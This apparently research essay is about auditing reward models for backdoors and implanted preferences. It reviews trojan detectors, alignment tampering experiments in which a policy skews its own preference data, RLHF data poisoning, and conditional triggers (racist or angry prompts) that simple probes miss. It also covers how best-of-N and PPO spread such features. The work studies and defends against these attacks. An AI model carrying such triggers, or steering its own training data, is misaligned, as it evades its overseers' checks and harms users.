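*T-Miner* (2021) describes a detector for trigger phrases in text classifiers. It generates short word sequences that push texts from one category into another, then looks for sequences that stand out in the classifier's internal representation, so it needs more access to the model than a paired probe does. It flagged all 240 poisoned classifiers in its test and three of the 240 clean ones, a false-positive rate of 1.25%. With so few false positives, the true rate could be from about 0.3% to 3.6%.

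All three false alarms came from the 40 clean classifiers for restaurant reviews, a rate of 7.5%. The detector had found sequences like "delicious gem phenomenal". The word "delicious" appeared in 20% of the positive training reviews, so the classifiers had learned to respond to it much as a poisoned classifier responds to its trigger. The overall rate of 1.25% averages four tasks that had no false alarms with one where natural preferences caused all three. An auditor of reward models should expect false alarm rates to vary in the same way, for example between company names and writing styles.

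Correct flags can be misleading too. In a further experiment with triggers made of very common words, the detector caught 125 of 150 poisoned classifiers, but in 63 of those 125 it recovered none of the trigger words and flagged some other sequence. An evaluation of a paired probe should therefore check whether the probe finds the implanted feature or only reacts to something else in the poisoned model.

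*PerD* (2022) is closer to a paired probe, because it measures how a classifier reacts to small changes in its input. A second classifier learns to tell poisoned from clean models by these reactions. The sentiment test used three model architectures, each with 12 clean and 8 poisoned models. The architectures reacted differently to the same inserted trigger, which is another reason to match the reference model to the suspect model. Even if a detector flagged none of the 36 clean models, its actual false-positive rate could be as high as 8%.

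The largest collection comes from a programme run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that the programme's evaluators trained 19,264 models for various tasks, about half of them with hidden triggers. False positives were a major problem throughout. Detectors often flagged ordinary errors as triggers, so the evaluators tried to make their models as accurate as possible, and the competing teams had to build filters. Models also developed "natural trojans", weaknesses learned from accidental patterns in clean data that work much like planted triggers. Methods that worked for one kind of model often failed for another, so error rates measured on classifiers can't be assumed to apply to reward models.

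Model size makes it difficult to measure reward models directly. The programme produced 3,672 sentiment classifiers, but its two detection rounds for large language models had only 24 and 147 models. Reward models with billions of parameters would be similarly expensive to produce, so a first study would have to use small ones.

Such a study could train 300 clean reward models with different random seeds and samples of preference data. If a probe flagged none of them, its false-positive rate would be below 1% with 95% confidence. Another 100 models would contain implanted entities, sentiments, triggers or length preferences at several strengths, including some so weak that the probe ought to miss them. A detection rate of 90% would be uncertain by about 6 percentage points either way. The thresholds should come from a separate group of clean models, and the people running the probe shouldn't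 know which models are poisoned. They should report errors both per feature and per model, since a probe that wrongly flags one feature in a thousand would flag most clean models if it tested a few thousand features.

An easier version could use the design of Baumgärtner and colleagues. Each of their 24 poisoned models had one of six target entities, so scoring each model on the other five would give 120 results for preferences that nobody implanted. These results would show for the first time how much reward models' reactions to such entities vary between training runs. The results might be slightly too high, since an implanted liking for one entity can spread to others. Comparing related targets, such as Pfizer and Coca Cola, with unrelated ones, such as refugees, would give some idea of how far it spreads.

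## Does a clean probe result mean that training is safe?

A clean result is good evidence that the reward model doesn't reward the feature itself, at least in the kinds of pairs the auditor tested. But training can still spread the feature through a policy's answers, as Hahm and colleagues showed with the policy that uses the word "AI" mainly in its better answers.

This process has been called alignment tampering, because the policy influences the preference data later used to train it. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model, fine-tuned on two kinds of answers to prompts containing the phrase "can you". Half the answers were accurate and safe, and used the word "AI" in nearly every sentence. The other half told the user to do something harmful and didn't use the word. On new prompts with "can you", 42.4% of the policy's answers contained "AI", compared with 11.8% on prompts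 without the phrase.

GPT-4.1 then ranked four of the policy's answers to each of 5,120 prompts by helpfulness and harmlessness. The best and worst answers to each prompt became a preference pair. In about 2,110 of these pairs only the better answer contained the word, and in about six only the worse one did. Nobody had changed a label or told GPT-4.1 to favour the word. Hahm and colleagues deliberately trained the link between the word and quality, and they leave open whether such a link would arise in ordinary training.

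### Finding where the preference arose

The reward model trained on these pairs favoured the version with the word in matched pairs, whereas GPT-4.1 preferred the version without it 79.4% of the time. The reward model's preference therefore didn't come from the labeller's own preference.

An auditor with access to the labeller and the data can trace other preferences in the same way. If the labeller favours the feature in matched pairs, it is the likely source. If it doesn't, but the feature still appears mostly in the preferred answers, then either those answers are better in other respects or someone has altered the labels. Relabelling a sample distinguishes between these two explanations. Hahm and colleagues took the cases in which GPT-4.1 had ranked an answer with the word first and one without it last, and found that two other language models, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, agreed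 with GPT-4.1 in more than 99% of them. Human annotators also judged answers to 993 prompts. The word appeared only in the best answer in 36.05% of cases, and only in the worst in 1.31%. The labels were therefore genuine judgements of quality, and the word was already associated with quality in the policy's answers.

GPT-4.1-mini wrote both versions of each pair in the reward model's probe, with instructions to mention AI frequently in one and keep everything else the same. If the labeller's pairs were similar, the 79.4% for the labeller, GPT-4.1, may reflect a penalty for repetition more than for the word "AI". Testing a placebo word, repeated equally often, would settle this. Either way, GPT-4.1 did not reward mentions of AI.

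### Reward models that passed the probe

A developer who found this preference might switch to a reward model from elsewhere. Hahm and colleagues tested four public reward models that score well on RewardBench. All four passed the keyword probe, usually preferring the version without the word. But when Hahm and colleagues used them for best-of-N sampling from the tampered policy, the share of selected answers containing the word rose with N for all four.

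The table compares the effect of the word in matched pairs with the difference between the policy's own answers with and without it. The reward models use different scales, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Reward model | Win rate with "AI", matched pairs | Mean difference, matched pairs | Mean difference, policy's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the tampered data | 76.9% | +0.61 | +8.48 |
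| Skywork (Llama 8B) | 24.2% | −4.52 | +31.06 |
| SARM | 13.8% | −0.03 | +0.09 |
| URM | 12.9% | −1.57 | +6.54 |
| QRM | 30.3% | −0.36 | +1.02 |

The signs differ because a matched pair holds quality fixed, whereas the policy's answers that contained the word also had better content. The difference in the last column is roughly the effect of the word plus the effect of the better content. If the Skywork model's penalty of 4.52 also applied to the policy's answers, the better content must have added about 35.6 points. The answers with the word still scored higher because the penalty was much smaller than that gain.

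The reward model in the first row did have a preference for the word, but that preference explains only about 0.61 of the 8.48 points, or 7%, so removing it would probably have made little difference to best-of-N.

The last column is the naive comparison of unmatched answers. It is a poor guide to *why* a reward model gives high scores, but it is the better guide to what selection will do, because best-of-N also chooses among whole answers. (These averages pool different prompts, so part of each difference may come from the prompts. Best-of-N itself compares only answers to the same prompt.)

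Further experiments support this explanation. When Hahm and colleagues made the answers with the word only slightly better than the others and trained a new reward model on the resulting preferences, the word's share rose from 11.0% to 33.2% as N went from 1 to 16. When the two kinds of answers were about equally good, it didn't rise. They also tested SARM, one of the four outside models, which had spread the word with the specially trained policy. When SARM selected among answers from two policies without that training, the word's share fell slightly between N = 4 and N = 16, from 15.6% to 13.4% for one policy and from 17.6% to 14.8% for the other.

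A biased reward model can also have an effect by itself. Hahm and colleagues trained the two ordinary policies with PPO against reward models that had learned from the tampered data. By the checkpoint with the best answers, the word's share had risen from 10.0% to 21.4% in one policy and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. With both causes present, the tampered policy had reached nearly 100% under PPO.

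Before training, an auditor can sample answers from the intended policy, use the reward model to pick the best of 16, and count how often the feature appears before and after selection. If the feature is more common after selection even though the matched probe is clean, the cause is probably in the policy's answers, and replacing the reward model is unlikely to help.

This count requires a suspected feature, but Hahm and colleagues also tested a method that doesn't. They sampled 512 answers to each of 200 prompts and checked whether the high-scoring and low-scoring answers formed separate clusters. The method flagged 50 prompts for the tampered policy and two for an ordinary one. The most common two-word phrase in the 50 prompts was "can you", but only 44% of them contained it, and the method missed 44% of all the prompts with that phrase. It therefore works better for suggesting features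 to investigate than for confirming suspicions.

### Reward models designed for robustness

Hahm and colleagues also trained three kinds of reward model meant to resist accidental patterns in preference data. InfoRM limits how much information about a response the reward model can use, keeping what helps predict the label. WARM averages the internal weights of several reward models. RRM adds training pairs in which the losing answer was written for a different prompt.

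| Reward model | Win rate with "AI", matched pairs | Mean difference | Highest share of answers with "AI" under PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.9% | +0.61 | about 100% |
| InfoRM | 87.0% | +0.60 | 59% |
| WARM | 96.8% | +0.64 | about 100% |
| RRM | 62.6% | +0.27 | 67% |

WARM's mean difference is almost the same as the standard model's, so its win rate of 96.8% seems to reflect a more consistent preference rather than a larger one. Averaging may explain this. It removes quirks that differ between the individual models, but they all learned from the same data that the word went with the better answer. InfoRM has a related problem, since the word did help predict the labels.

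InfoRM and RRM slowed the spread of the word under PPO, but also slowed the improvement in quality. GPT-4.1 preferred the final policy's answers to the original policy's 64% of the time with InfoRM and 70% with RRM, against more than 90% with WARM. In best-of-N sampling, the word's share rose almost identically with all three, although their win rates in the probe ranged from 62.6% to 96.8%. One would expect this if selection depended mostly on the difference in quality between responses.

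Repeatedly collecting new preferences from the trained policy limited the word's spread better. By the fifth round, both answers contained the word in 64.5% of the preference pairs, so the labels provided little signal for rewarding it. As a result, its share rose much more slowly, but quality also improved more slowly.

### Preferences that simple pairs miss

In the cases so far, the probe correctly measured the word's effect on the reward model's score. A probe can also miss a preference because none of its response pairs meet the conditions that trigger the preference.

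An implanted preference may depend on the prompt. For example, a reward model might favour a company only in answers about health. Testing 50 brands on each of 20 topics would take 1,000 tests.

A probe on the right topic may still miss a preference that appears only when the prompt is extreme enough. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a language model trained to produce sexist text only when the user makes an openly racist remark. Mild remarks generally did not trigger the behavior, and the training included near misses that taught the model when not to react. A reward model with a similar condition would pass a probe that used only mild examples. Testing three levels of intensity triples the number of tests to 3,000, so starting with the strongest version of each condition takes fewer tests.

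A preference may also require two features together. Suppose a reward model favours Coca-Cola only in answers that also mention a price. The auditor then needs four versions of each answer, for example with these fictitious scores:

| | No price | Price |
|---|---|---|
| No brand | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Coca-Cola | 1.9 | 2.8 |

The brand adds 0.1 points without a price and 1.1 with one, so the combination itself adds 1.0. A probe that used only answers without prices would have found 0.1. If a rewriter tends to change the second feature, as with capitals, the additivity assumption behind double rewriting also fails, and a program should make the edits instead of the rewriter.

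A list of 100 features contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three, and a list of 1,000 contains 499,500 pairs. The amount of scoring needn't grow as quickly, because one text can serve many tests. If a program adds ten randomly chosen features to each of 20,000 answers, any two of the 100 features appear together in about 180 answers. However, an answer with ten insertions reads oddly and may break a condition. The cut-off must also rise with the number of combinations tested.

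Finally, a preference may respond to a diffuse property, such as the user's emotion. In *GREAT*, researchers poisoned language models to give harmful answers when a violent request came with an angry remark. Neither condition is a fixed string. The strongest attacks worked about as often with angry remarks that weren't in the training data as with ones that were. The main experiments measured the trained policies' answers, so they don't show how large a reward difference a probe would find.

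To look for such a preference, the auditor could write angry and calm versions of both violent and harmless requests. For each version, the reward model scores a compliant answer and a refusal. It would be suspicious if anger raised the score of compliance relative to refusal only when the request was violent. Other emotions, such as fear or sadness, can serve as placebos. Six emotions, ten kinds of request and three levels of intensity make 180 combinations. Each combination needs a few dozen wordings, which increase the number of scores but not the number of tests.

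The breadth of such a trigger also helps the auditor, because many clear expressions of anger should set off a preference tied to anger. To set off a preference tied to "velmora quint", a probe must contain that exact phrase or something close to it. But the auditor must first think to test for anger, and the list of possible properties (emotions, dialects, professions, political views) is open-ended.

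Even for a feature on the list, a probe measures an average effect, while training favors whatever wording scores highest. In *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, GPT-4o repeatedly reworded both answers in a pair, at the points where the reward model's score was most sensitive, until the ranking reversed. The rewording was supposed to preserve the meaning. A policy can't see these sensitive points directly, but over many thousands of samples it may produce wordings that a few hundred ordinary pairs would never contain.

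### When a measured preference doesn't change the policy

Not every preference in the reward model will reach the policy. In the experiments by Rando and Tramèr, poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough for the trigger to reverse many of the reward model's rankings, but the policies trained with PPO became clearly harmful only when the poisoned share reached about 5%. A share of 3% was enough if training made a second pass through the data, or if all the poisoned conversations were about one topic.

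The experiments don't establish why so much more poisoning was necessary. Rando and Tramèr suggest that this kind of training tolerates mislabelled data because human annotators often disagree. They also note that heavier poisoning makes the reward model more confident and gives the policy more prompts on which a harmful answer earns a high score. A policy that almost never writes harmful answers would have few chances to receive this reward.

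For best-of-N, simple arithmetic gives an upper limit. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact probability that best-of-N selects a given response. If a share p of the policy's answers has the feature, it follows that the share among the selected answers can be at most

1 − (1 − p)^N

The share of selected answers with the feature reaches this limit only if an answer with the feature always beats one without it. With p = 0.1% and N = 16, the limit is 1.6%, however strongly the reward model favours the feature. This fits the failed entity attacks, in which the policies rarely produced the desired mention, although some of the reward models had win rates above 82.8%. When the feature is common, the limit is too high to offer protection. Hahm and colleagues trained one policy that used the word "AI" in 45.4% of its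 answers, whether or not the prompt contained "can you". With N = 4, the limit for this policy is 91%, and the observed share was 81.6%. With N = 16, the observed share rose to 97.2%.

A rare feature can still spread if the developer repeatedly selects answers and fine-tunes the policy on them. If answers with the feature always win, and the policy learns to produce the feature exactly as often as it appears in the selected answers, three rounds of best-of-16 raise its share from 0.1% to 1.6%, then 23%, then 98%. Real features don't always win, but a low starting share is weak reassurance when the developer plans several rounds.

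Reinforcement learning can in principle go further in a single run. At its theoretical optimum, it would multiply an answer's odds by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the weight of the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. If a brand adds 0.8 points and appears in 0.1% of otherwise similar answers, then with β = 0.1 its odds would grow by a factor of e^8, or about 2,980, and its share would rise to 75%. Actual training may stop long before that, because the bonus affects training only when a sampled answer contains the brand, which is rare at first.

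The speed of training also depends on the policy. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow when the reward model gives similar scores to all the answers a policy is likely to write. The same reward model can give widely spread scores to one policy's answers and nearly identical scores to another's. Their theorem concerns the overall variance of the scores, and a brand is only one source of that variance. If nothing else about the answers differs, a bonus b on a feature with frequency p contributes b²p(1 − p) to the variance. For the 0.8-point bonus, this is 0.00064 at a frequency of 0.1% and 250 times as much, 0.16, at a frequency of 50%.

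An auditor who finds that a preference has had no effect on one policy should therefore repeat the count before the developer uses the same reward model for another policy. If the second policy already names the brand in 20% of its answers, the limit for best-of-16 is 97% instead of 1.6%.
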